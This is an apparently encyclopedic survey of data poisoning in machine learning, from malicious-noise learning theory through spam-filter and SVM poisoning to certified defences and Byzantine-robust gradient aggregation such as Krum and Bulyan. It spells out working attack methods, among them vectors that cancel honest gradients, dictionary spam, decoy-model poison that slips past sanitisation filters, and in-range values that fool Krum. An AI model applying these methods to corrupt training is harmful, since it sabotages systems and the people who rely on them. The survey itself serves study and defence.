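# Data poisoning of neural network training and the search for provable defences

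## What it means to poison training, and what a proof of safety says

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the material a machine learning system learns from. An attacker adds or alters training examples, or tampers with the numerical corrections that the training program computes from them, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which someone alters a photograph or a sentence to fool a model that has already been trained. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats the two as separate classes of attack in its taxonomy.

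Poisoning is possible because developers usually gather training data from the web, customers and outside suppliers, in amounts too large to check by hand. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker may need only a user account to poison a system that learns from its users. A few of the many proposed defences come with a mathematical proof, but the value of such a proof depends on exactly what it covers.

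### How training works, and where an attacker gets in

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. If the network sorts photographs, each training example is a photograph x with its correct label y, such as "cat". A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on one example. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of each entry from its parameter therefore lowers the loss.

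One example makes a poor guide, so the training program draws a batch of examples B, computes a gradient for each, and averages them. The update is

θ ← θ − α · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇L(θ; x, y)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, α for the step size (the learning rate), and the sum runs over the batch. The program repeats this with fresh batches, often many thousands of times. The procedure is stochastic gradient descent, and nearly all neural network training uses some version of it. The steps depend on one another: a bad push at step one changes the parameters at which the program computes every later gradient, including the gradients of perfectly honest examples.

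An attacker can enter this loop by contributing examples, so that the learner computes gradients on data the attacker chose. An attacker can also contribute gradients directly when many machines share the work. In that setup, a central server sends out the current parameters, each machine (a "worker") computes a gradient on its own share of the data, and the server averages the gradients it receives. In federated learning, the participants keep their data to themselves, so the server sees only their updates. A Byzantine worker is one that may return any vector. The term comes from distributed computing and also covers accidents. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, skewed local data and deliberate attacks among the causes.

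Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, describe both routes in a single framework, where every participant sends either a data point or a gradient at each step. An attacker who sends gradients has more freedom. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A gradient has an entry for every parameter in the model, usually far more than 3,072, and a Byzantine worker can set each entry to any value. An attacker who sends images can produce only the gradients that result from some image and label.

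### One worker against the average

Suppose a server trains a model with a single parameter by averaging the gradients from ten workers. Nine are honest and each sends the gradient 1. The tenth sends −19. The sum is 9 − 19 = −10, so the average is −1. The server moves the parameter as far as it would have with only the honest gradients, but in the opposite direction, and the loss on the honest data goes up.

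Nothing about −1 is special. To make the average come out at any value u, the tenth worker sends 10u − 9. With n workers, of whom the first n − 1 send honest vectors V₁, …, Vₙ₋₁, the attacker sends

Vₙ = n·u − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

The honest vectors cancel, and the average is u. The formula applies to each entry separately, so having more parameters does not make a model safer.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the server cannot protect itself by giving some workers more weight than others. If the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ with any fixed non-zero weights, an attacker who controls worker n can send (u − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ, which makes the sum equal u, the vector the attacker wants. If λₙ is tiny, the attacker sends a larger vector. Setting λₙ to zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which worker to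 exclude.

The formula assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else is sending and that the server will accept any number. The first assumption matters less than it seems to, because an attacker who misjudges the honest sum by e misses the target by only e/n. Defenders can target the second, since −19 is easy to spot among nine 1s. From 2017 onwards, researchers designed robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average with a calculation that outliers cannot shift as far. But honest gradients in real training differ from one another, so a patient attacker can avoid standing out by sending values within their normal range.

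A contributor of examples cannot simply write down −19. Steinhardt and colleagues still consider a learner who trains naively on all the data "doomed to failure", because a single poisoned example can sometimes change the model arbitrarily.

### What the attacker wants

An availability attack, which some authors call untargeted or indiscriminate, aims to make the model useless in general. This is the crudest goal and the easiest to notice. According to NIST, a developer who monitors ordinary accuracy will usually catch it. Bouaziz and colleagues add a variant in which the attacker only slows training, which is expensive when the model is large.

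A targeted attack changes the model's output on particular inputs the attacker chooses, without modifying those inputs, and leaves the other outputs unchanged. If the attacker wants one photograph in ten thousand misclassified, overall accuracy hardly changes, so monitoring it won't reveal the attack.

In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings whenever a traffic cone is in view. The attacker has to act twice, first planting the association during training and then putting the trigger in front of the finished model.

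### What the attacker may do

A claim that a defence "works" means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. The meaning of the numbers in this field depends on these choices.

Papers on data poisoning differ in which changes they let the attacker make to the training data and how they count them. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker insert examples but not alter existing ones, because systems take in new data all the time, whereas editing stored data requires breaking into the system. Other papers also allow deletion and replacement. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) sets out six combinations of these changes and counts a replaced example as one change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts it as two, a removal and an insertion, so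 its main result for CIFAR-10, a tolerance of nine insertions or deletions, covers only four replacements. Comparisons between papers that overlook this difference can easily be off by a factor of two.

Threat models also differ in how much the attacker can change each example. An unbounded attacker can insert anything. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) defines a bounded attacker, who picks up to n examples and moves each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Some threat models restrict which part of the example can change. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter labels, inputs or both. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps a label that looks right to a person. This suits cases in which someone other than the attacker does the labelling,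 such as malware detection, where attackers can submit files but antivirus tools assign the labels.

The poison budget is the most that the attacker can change, stated either as a count or as a fraction. When Steinhardt and colleagues write of 30% poisoned data, they mean 30 poisoned examples added to every 100 clean ones, which is about 23% of the final set. Bouaziz and colleagues instead give the poisoned share of the final batch. Some budgets cover the whole data set, but Sosnin and colleagues assume one that starts afresh with every batch, which can add up to much more poison.

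Security researchers also classify attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what they can learn by querying the model, and grey-box attackers fall in between. People who want proofs nearly always assume a white-box attacker. This follows an old rule of cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. It also makes the proof more general, because a proof that holds against an attacker who knows everything holds against those who know less. The drawback is that the assumption is pessimistic, since the real attacker may be much weaker than the one in the theorem.

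The threat model of Bouaziz and colleagues shows how much detail a full description of an attacker needs. Their attacker knows the current parameters, the update method and the aggregation rule. The attacker cannot see the honest batch, but has a separate sample of similar data and can craft new poison at every step. The poison makes up between 1% and 48% of the batch, and in the main experiments every poisoned image must have valid pixel values. Most work on data poisoning lets the attacker prepare the poison only once, before training starts, so an attack that succeeds under these rules may not work in that setting.

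### Tested defences and proved ones

Defences are usually empirical: researchers devise a filter or a change to training, run the known attacks against it, and report how many fail. Steinhardt and colleagues argued that the space of possible attacks is almost unlimited, so success against known attacks is no evidence about an attack designed with the defence in mind. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) showed that such attacks can defeat data sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before training. NIST still describes many of the available protections as empirical, adopted because they seem to work.

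To certify training against poisoning, the defender first fixes a threat model, which determines the set T(D) of all data sets that an attacker within the budget could make from the data set D. The defender then proves that some desirable property holds for every model that training could produce from a member of T(D). *MIBP-Cert* (2024) expresses this as program verification, with the threat model as the precondition and the desired property as the postcondition. The defender doesn't have to foresee which attack will be used. Retraining the model on every member of T(D) is infeasible, because there are roughly 5 × 10³⁶ ways to delete just nine examples from a set of 50,000. The proof therefore has to exploit some structure in how training uses the data.

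Certificates differ in the property they establish. Levine and Feizi certify one prediction at a time. They split the training data among many small models, which vote on each test input, and they compute a number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the winning class. The standard summary is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a given budget of changes. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, the vote is correct on about 70% of test images without an attack, and certified accuracy is about 50% at a budget of nine. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) applies the same idea to models that output a number, such as a price. The user sets a lower and an upper limit, and the certificate gives a number of changes to the training data that cannot push the prediction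 outside them.

Other certificates concern overall error. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss on test data that any attack within the budget can cause. Their bound is approximate and assumes that the data set is large enough for training loss to track test loss, and that discarding outliers does little damage to the honest data. *Run-Off Election* (2023) distinguishes certifying individual test points from certifying test accuracy as a whole. Neither determines the other. Suppose a model classifies ten test images correctly, and an attacker can spoil any one of them but never two at once. Certified accuracy is zero because no single image is safe, yet accuracy can never fall below 90%. The gap arises because certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget again on each image. Conversely, a guarantee of 90% overall accuracy doesn't protect any particular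 image, because a targeted attack can succeed if its target is among the remaining 10%.

The third kind of proof concerns the trained model itself. Sosnin and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit for each parameter that enclose every value training could reach under the threat model. If the lowest possible score for "cat" across all parameters within these limits is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack can change that prediction. Repeating the check across a test set gives a lower limit on accuracy. The method is flexible, but the limits also allow combinations of parameter values that no attack could produce, so the guarantee can be much weaker than the truth.

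Because of that looseness, a prediction without a certificate may still be safe, and only a successful attack would show otherwise. Sosnin and colleagues use two terms from software verification. A method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies everything true. Most certificates against poisoning are sound but incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method that is both sound and complete for unmodified training. Some certificates also hold only with high probability. The one in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) has a chance of error α that the defender sets in advance.

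Even a sound and certain proof covers only the attacks in its threat model. A certificate for nine inserted examples doesn't show whether training is safe against ten, and a real attacker may insert more than nine. The defender has to justify the limit using knowledge of who could have contributed data and how much. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the training code instead of the data.

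A certified prediction can be wrong. If a program ignores its training data and answers "cat" to every photograph, no amount of poison changes its output. Every prediction is therefore certified at every budget, but with ten equally common classes only one in ten is right. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct answers. For a new photograph whose correct answer is unknown, a certificate of the kind that Levine and Feizi provide establishes that up to a stated number of insertions or deletions in the training data did not change the output. The certificate still holds if the model would have called a dog a cat after training on the honest data alone. It also applies only to that photograph. Adding a trigger in the corner creates a different input, which needs its own certificate.

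## Malicious-noise theory, early attacks and the first certificate, 1985 to 2018

Theorists studied poisoned training long before it became a practical worry. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning from examples that theorists still use, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives examples from an unknown distribution and, whatever that distribution is, must with high probability produce a rule that errs on less than a fraction e of new cases. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) dropped the assumption that every example is genuine. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability β that an adversary supplies it. The adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and can return anything.

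Valiant found algorithms that can learn some simple logical rules despite a small rate β of malicious errors, and suspected that learning was "only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, confirmed this by proving that if β is e/(1+e) or more, no learner can guarantee an error below e, however much data or computing time it has. The theorem requires only that the learning problem include two candidate rules that each accept a case the other rejects, with at least one case that both accept and one that both reject.

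### Two worlds that look the same

The proof describes two situations in which the right answers differ but the learner receives identical data. Suppose a program has to sort mail into wanted mail and spam, with an error below 10% on each. As in Kearns and Li's set-up, it can ask for examples of either kind. Personal letters are always wanted and pill adverts are always spam. In world 1, newsletters are wanted and coupons are spam, while in world 2 it's the other way round. Nine-tenths of wanted mail is letters in both worlds, and nine-tenths of spam is pill adverts. The program asks for wanted mail and receives 110 messages, ten of them from the attacker:

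| | Honest examples of wanted mail | Poison | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 90 letters, 10 newsletters | 10 coupons | 90 letters, 10 newsletters, 10 coupons |
| World 2 | 90 letters, 10 coupons | 10 newsletters | 90 letters, 10 newsletters, 10 coupons |

The attacker does the same with the examples of spam. The program still has to classify newsletters as wanted mail or spam. If it treats them as wanted, it lets through 10% of the spam in world 2. If it treats them as spam, it throws away 10% of the wanted mail in world 1. Either way, it misses its target in one of the two worlds, and more data won't help, because the proportions stay the same.

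The attacker supplied 10 of the 110 messages, which is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. In general, the two worlds match when the share of poison, β, equals the share of honest examples the attacker has to imitate, (1 − β)e. Solving for β gives e/(1+e). An attacker with a larger share can submit honest examples some of the time.

Rearranging the formula gives β/(1 − β) as the lowest error a learner can guarantee. This is the ratio of poisoned to honest examples, so with ten poisoned examples for every hundred honest ones, no learner can guarantee an error below 10%.

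Accidental errors are much less harmful than malicious ones. Kearns and Li contrast their result with earlier work by Angluin and Laird on labels that flip at random, where efficient algorithms can learn some kinds of rule at any flip rate below one half. Random flips affect all kinds of example equally, so the correct labels remain in the majority everywhere. An attacker can instead concentrate the errors on a few kinds of email, such as newsletters and coupons, so that wrong labels outnumber correct ones there.

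Kearns and Li also proved that learning is possible when the malicious share β is within a constant factor of the limit. If β is less than e/4 and there is enough data, a rule that comes close to minimising disagreements with the training examples has an error below e, though finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computing. The number of examples needed also grows steeply near the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing a malicious share Δ below e/(1+e) needs on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the first term.

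### Poisoning spam filters

Spam filters made the problem a practical one. A personalised filter retrains on the mail its user receives, so anyone who can email that user can contribute a training example.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, padded spam with common words to attack a naive Bayes filter. This kind of filter estimates from past mail how strongly each word indicates spam and combines the estimates. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and added to each spam message 102 words chosen at random from the thousand most common in English. The filter still caught the spam, but it now treated everyday words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail. Legitimate messages rose from 15% to 33% of everything it blocked, and from about 6% to 16% in a version that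 ignored uninformative words.

Stern and colleagues doubted that this would work outside the laboratory. Every spam message in their experiment carried the padding, so a real attack would need the largest spammers to cooperate, and any who didn't cooperate would get more of their own mail delivered. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attempts and was also unimpressed. Graham-Cumming then tested a new attack, which dilutes the evidence attached to genuine spam words by flooding a filter with messages that each contain one nonsense word. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning is real "but either impractical or defeatable".

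That looks too optimistic in light of Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their target was SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would correctly label the attacker's mail as spam before training on it. So the attacker never needs a false label. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score

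P(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of the spam messages in the training data that contain w, and h is the share of the legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a colleague's surname appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0, strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker then sends 101 spam messages containing the surname, and the score jumps to 0.83. (SpamBayes smooths these scores, so the real change is a little smaller.)

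Each word's score depends only on its own counts, so the attacker loses nothing by adding more words. The ideal poisoned message would contain every word the victim might receive, and Nelson and colleagues approximated it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. With 10,000 messages in the training set, 101 such emails were enough to make the filter useless to most people. The 1% figure is somewhat misleading because these emails are enormous. At 2% of the messages, the poisoned emails contained about seven times as many words as all the other mail combined.

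They also tried to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. One of their two defences, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how each message affects the filter's performance and discards messages that significantly harm it. This defence greatly reduced the damage from the dictionary attack.

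### Choosing poison when retraining changes everything

The dictionary attack needs no clever calculation because words don't interact in SpamBayes. In most learners they do: one new example can change how the model treats everything else. The attacker then faces a two-level optimisation problem. If D_c is the honest data, D_p the poison and θ the model's parameters, the attacker wants to

choose D_p to maximise L(θ̂; D_test), where θ̂ = the θ that minimises L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

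The second half is the learner's training, which is nested inside the attacker's problem, so checking a single candidate for D_p requires training a model on it. Finding an exact solution is generally infeasible.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a workable approximation for one popular learner, the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. An SVM usually trains on the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side of the margin, at least 1 for a misclassified one, and larger the further an example lies on the wrong side. The trained SVM satisfies a known set of equations, from which an attacker can calculate how the solution changes when one training point moves slightly, and hence whether the error on new data rises or falls. The attacker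 copies an honest example, gives it the wrong label, and moves it in small steps in the direction that raises the error fastest, updating the SVM after each step.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of digits, such as 7 against 1, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the runs they show, adding a single poisoned image to 100 honest ones raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. A random label flip did less damage. The poisoned image became a blurred mixture of the two digits. Results varied a lot between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small data sets.

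The same idea works for other smooth loss functions. For a poisoned input x̃, the rate at which the test loss changes as x̃ moves is

−gᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃

The last factor is the change in the gradient of the training point's loss with respect to the parameters as the point moves. Multiplying by −H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts that change into a shift in the trained model's parameters. Multiplying by g, the average gradient on the test data, converts the shift into a change in test loss. Working with H⁻¹ is the slow step because it has a row and a column for every parameter.

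### A certificate for outlier removal

Biggio and colleagues attacked an SVM with no defences. An obvious defence is to discard suspicious examples before training, and Steinhardt and colleagues asked how much damage the best possible attack could do to a learner that does this. They studied two filters based on the centre (the average position) of each class. The sphere filter discards any point too far from the centre of its class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. F denotes the set of points that pass both filters.

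Their bound gets rid of the two-level structure in three moves. The first uses the assumptions described earlier to replace the loss on test data with the average loss on the honest training data. The second uses the fact that a loss is never negative, so adding the poison's loss can only make the total larger. The attacker and the learner are now fighting over a single quantity, the total training loss, which one wants high and the other low:

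M = max over D_p inside F of min over θ of (1/n)·L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

where n is the number of honest examples. The third move reverses the order of play and lets the attacker choose after seeing the model. This can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper bound. It is also much easier to calculate, because against a fixed model the best attack puts every poisoned example on the one permitted point with the highest loss. With p poisoned examples per honest one, this gives

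M ≤ U(θ) = (1/n)·L(θ; D_c) + p · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

Every choice of θ produces a valid bound, and the defender wants the lowest. The algorithm starts with all parameters at zero. In each round it finds the permitted point that the current model handles worst, computes U, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After p·n rounds, the smallest U computed is the bound. The collected points form an actual attack, and training on them shows the loss this attack causes.

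Steinhardt and colleagues proved that for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, the gap between the bound and the attack is at most the algorithm's average regret. This is how much worse, per round, its sequence of models did than the best single model chosen with hindsight. Standard methods bring average regret towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so the gap becomes small with enough data.

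The results depended heavily on the data. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each reduced to 2,048 numbers by an existing neural network. With 30 poisoned examples per hundred honest ones, the certified limits on error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. No attack tested on either dataset pushed the error above 4%. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative, three poisoned reviews per hundred raised the error from 12% to 23%. The IMDB model has 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, and its two class centres lie close together. An attacker can therefore do a lot of harm with poisoned reviews that don't look like outliers.

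The bound doesn't apply to neural networks because their loss isn't convex, and without a convex loss an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Calculating the bound also requires clean data separated from the poisoned data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

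### When the poison moves the filter

The certified figures of 7% and 10% come from an "oracle" filter that knows the true centre of each class. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. Suppose a class has 50 honest examples and the attacker adds 30 more, all at the same spot. The estimated centre moves three-eighths of the way towards that spot. The line between the two centres rotates, and the slab filter rotates with it, so it admits points it would have rejected before.

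Steinhardt and colleagues used this effect to raise the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, again with 30 poisoned examples per hundred honest ones. On Dogfish the error rose from 1% to 22%. The set of permitted points now depends on the attack, and the average of two permitted attacks may not be permitted, so the proof that the bound and the attack nearly match no longer applies. With five or fewer poisoned examples per hundred, the centres barely move, and they could still certify both data sets.

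In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested whether filtering could contain an attacker who could add at most three examples per hundred. They used five filters that estimate what is normal from the poisoned data. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three each removed one kind of point: those far from their nearest neighbours, those that a first model fitted badly, or those that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. They ran the filters one at a time and scored each attack by the smallest increase in error it caused across the five.

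Their attacks combine two ideas. The first is to put the poisoned points close together, so that none looks isolated and the model is more likely to fit them than a single outlier. In principle, clustering doesn't limit what the attacker can achieve. Koh and colleagues proved that, for SVMs and the similar method of logistic regression, if the filter is fixed, any model an attacker can produce with many different poisoned points can also be produced with copies of just two, one in each class. The sphere and slab filters are harder to evade by clustering, because a few points can't move a class centre very far. The second idea, used against those filters, is to search only among points that the filter will accept.

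The second idea makes the two-level problem much easier by settling on the outcome first. The attacker picks a "decoy" model θ_d that does badly on test data but fits the honest training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for permitted poison that satisfies

Σ over D_c of ∇ℓ(θ_d; x, y) + Σ over D_p of ∇ℓ(θ_d; x, y) = 0

With a convex loss, training stops where the total gradient is zero, so the learner ends up at the decoy and the attacker doesn't have to retrain for each candidate. On a data set of Enron emails, this method took 27 seconds to find an attack that raised the error to 17%, while the older gradient method took 286 minutes. The decoy also helps the attacker get past the filter that removes badly fitted points, because the attacker knows roughly what the final model will be and can choose poison that it fits well.

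With three poisoned examples per hundred, the strongest attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The earlier gradient attack, without improvements, never raised the error above 10% on Enron. The error barely changed on MNIST-1-7 and rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, in line with the 2017 certificates. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far any one example can move the model, sometimes increased the damage because the model became less able to fit both the poisoned and the honest data.

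These attackers had the advantage of knowing the honest training data, the training procedure and even the test set. Their poisoned emails were lists of word counts that didn't have to form sentences, so a person reading them might notice something odd, a weakness that clean-label attacks from 2017 onwards were designed to remove. Still, the standard outlier detectors used as defences in the experiment failed on both text data sets.

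### What remained of the theorem

Kearns and Li's theorem gives the lowest worst-case error that any learner can guarantee, and a particular learner can do far worse. With three poisoned examples per hundred, the limit is an error of 3%, but the Enron filter reached 24%. In theory, a learner that minimises the number of mistakes on its training data can reach the limit, given enough examples and a rule that classifies all the clean data correctly. The Enron filter, an SVM, minimises hinge loss instead, so a single badly placed point can count for more than several clean ones. It also had only 4,137 training emails for more than 5,000 word features.

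The certified error of 7% on MNIST-1-7 is below the theorem's limit of 30% but does not contradict it, because the theorem applies to learners that must work on any distribution. The oracle filter is given the location of the real 1s and 7s, which rules out the alternative distribution that the attacker would need to imitate.

The limit of e/(1+e), which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) still states, assumes that the learner's rule always gives the same answer for the same input. In the mail example, a program that tosses a coin for each newsletter and each coupon has an error of 5% in both worlds, half the lowest error that any fixed rule can guarantee. This is why *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives a higher threshold, 2e/(1+2e). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can do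 better than this halving, but to achieve it, their own method needed more examples than there are possible inputs. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, achieved it with a reasonable amount of data, using a random mixture of rules that each take a majority vote among a few simpler ones.

Blanc also found that fixed rules can do about as well as random ones if no single input is very common. That condition is probably closer to real photographs and emails than the case where every newsletter is identical.

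The attacker in all these results cannot choose which honest examples to displace. A stronger model, "nasty noise", lets the attacker inspect the whole data set and then rewrite a fraction η of the examples, chosen freely. No fixed rule can then guarantee an error below 2η. Blanc proved that randomised rules can guarantee 1.5η but no lower in general. They can reach η if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs or has a large enough sample of inputs, even unlabelled ones, that the attacker hasn't touched.

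## Replacing the average of gradients with a robust rule, from 2017

Ignoring one −19 among nine 1s is easy. A robust aggregation rule has to ignore malicious gradients that are vectors of a million entries, sent by attackers who know the rule.

In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues defined the setting that most later work follows closely. The server is trusted, and at most f of the n workers are Byzantine. The honest workers draw their examples independently from the same source, so each honest gradient is the true gradient plus a random error that averages to zero. The Byzantine workers can coordinate, and they see the honest gradients before choosing what to send.

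### Krum, MultiKrum and the medians

One idea is to pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Two attackers can defeat this rule. Suppose five honest workers send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. One attacker sends −29 and an accomplice sends −4. The average of all seven numbers is then −4. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the numbers, so the server picks the accomplice's −4.

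Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, avoids this by ignoring distant vectors. The server gives each vector Vᵢ a score,

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other vectors nearest to Vᵢ

and uses the vector with the lowest score as the update. With seven workers and two attackers, each vector has three neighbours. If both attackers send −19, the scores are:

| Gradient | Three nearest | Score |
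|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.45 |
| −19 (each) | −19, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 + 380.25 + 396.01 = 776.26 |

Krum returns 1.2. The two attackers' gradients are close to each other, but Krum scores each gradient by its distances to its three nearest neighbours, so each attacker's score must include the distances to two honest gradients, which are far away.

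Krum can still choose a Byzantine vector, so the proof has to show that the harm is limited when it does. The chosen vector's score is no higher than any honest vector's score. An honest vector's score leaves out the f + 1 vectors farthest from it. Since only f workers are Byzantine, at least one of those left out is honest, and every neighbour included in the score is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest vectors therefore limit the chosen vector's score, and so limit how far it can be from the true gradient.

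MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest gradients than Krum. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version that removes the vector Krum selects and runs Krum again on the rest, but they left the proof for MultiKrum open.

Other rules adapt the median. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest; some versions instead average the values nearest the median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, which in one dimension is the ordinary median. Because the distances aren't squared, each vector has the same influence however far away it is, so a minority can't move the result arbitrarily far.

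On the seven numbers in the table, the plain average is −4.7, the median is 0.9, the trimmed mean is 0.8 and MultiKrum with m = 5 gives 1.0. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) also describes practical advantages of the medians over Krum. Krum compares every pair of vectors, so its computation time grows with n², while that of a coordinate-wise median grows with n. Krum also needs a value for f, which a server may not know.

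Krum's guarantee requires fairly accurate honest gradients. Let g be the true gradient, d the number of parameters and σ the standard deviation of an honest gradient's error in each parameter, so that a typical honest gradient misses g by a distance of √d·σ. If 2f + 2 < n, Krum's expected output is within 90 degrees of g, and so points downhill on the loss, whenever

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

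For 20 workers with four attackers, η is about 9.5, so the typical error, √d·σ, must be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the error, but cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples. The true gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, while the error may not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that training reaches a nearly flat region, where the gradient is no longer than η·√d·σ. In that region, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

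### One large change among a million parameters

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that "convergence is not enough" because the loss of a neural network isn't convex, so an attacker may be able to steer training to a nearly flat region where the model is useless.

Krum can miss a large change to a single parameter because it compares gradients by distance, which combines the differences in all parameters into one number. If honest gradients vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². If an attacker sends the honest average with one entry changed by δ, the squared distance from that vector to each honest one is about dσ² + δ². The change can therefore reach σ√d before the malicious vector is further from the honest ones than they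 are from each other. In a network with a million parameters, the attacker can change one entry of the gradient by a thousand standard deviations every round.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on MNIST and CIFAR-10, found it highly effective, and proposed a rule called Bulyan to stop it. Bulyan works in two stages, as *FedGraM* (2025) describes. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f vectors. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. A vector with one extreme entry may survive the first stage, but the second discards that entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this cuts the attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d.

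However, Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers. Its second stage needs an honest majority among the selected vectors, so it requires n ≥ 4f + 3, meaning fewer than a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine. With 20 workers and four attackers, it selects 12 vectors and then averages only four values per parameter.

### Small changes that all point the same way

Bulyan guards against large changes, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers don't need them. In the seven-worker example, suppose both attackers send 0.6, which is within the honest range of 0.5 to 1.4. Each attacker's value is then identical to the other's and 0.1 away from an honest one, so its Krum score is 0.10, the lowest of all.

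| Rule | Both attackers send −19 | Both attackers send 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −4.71 | 0.89 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 0.6 |
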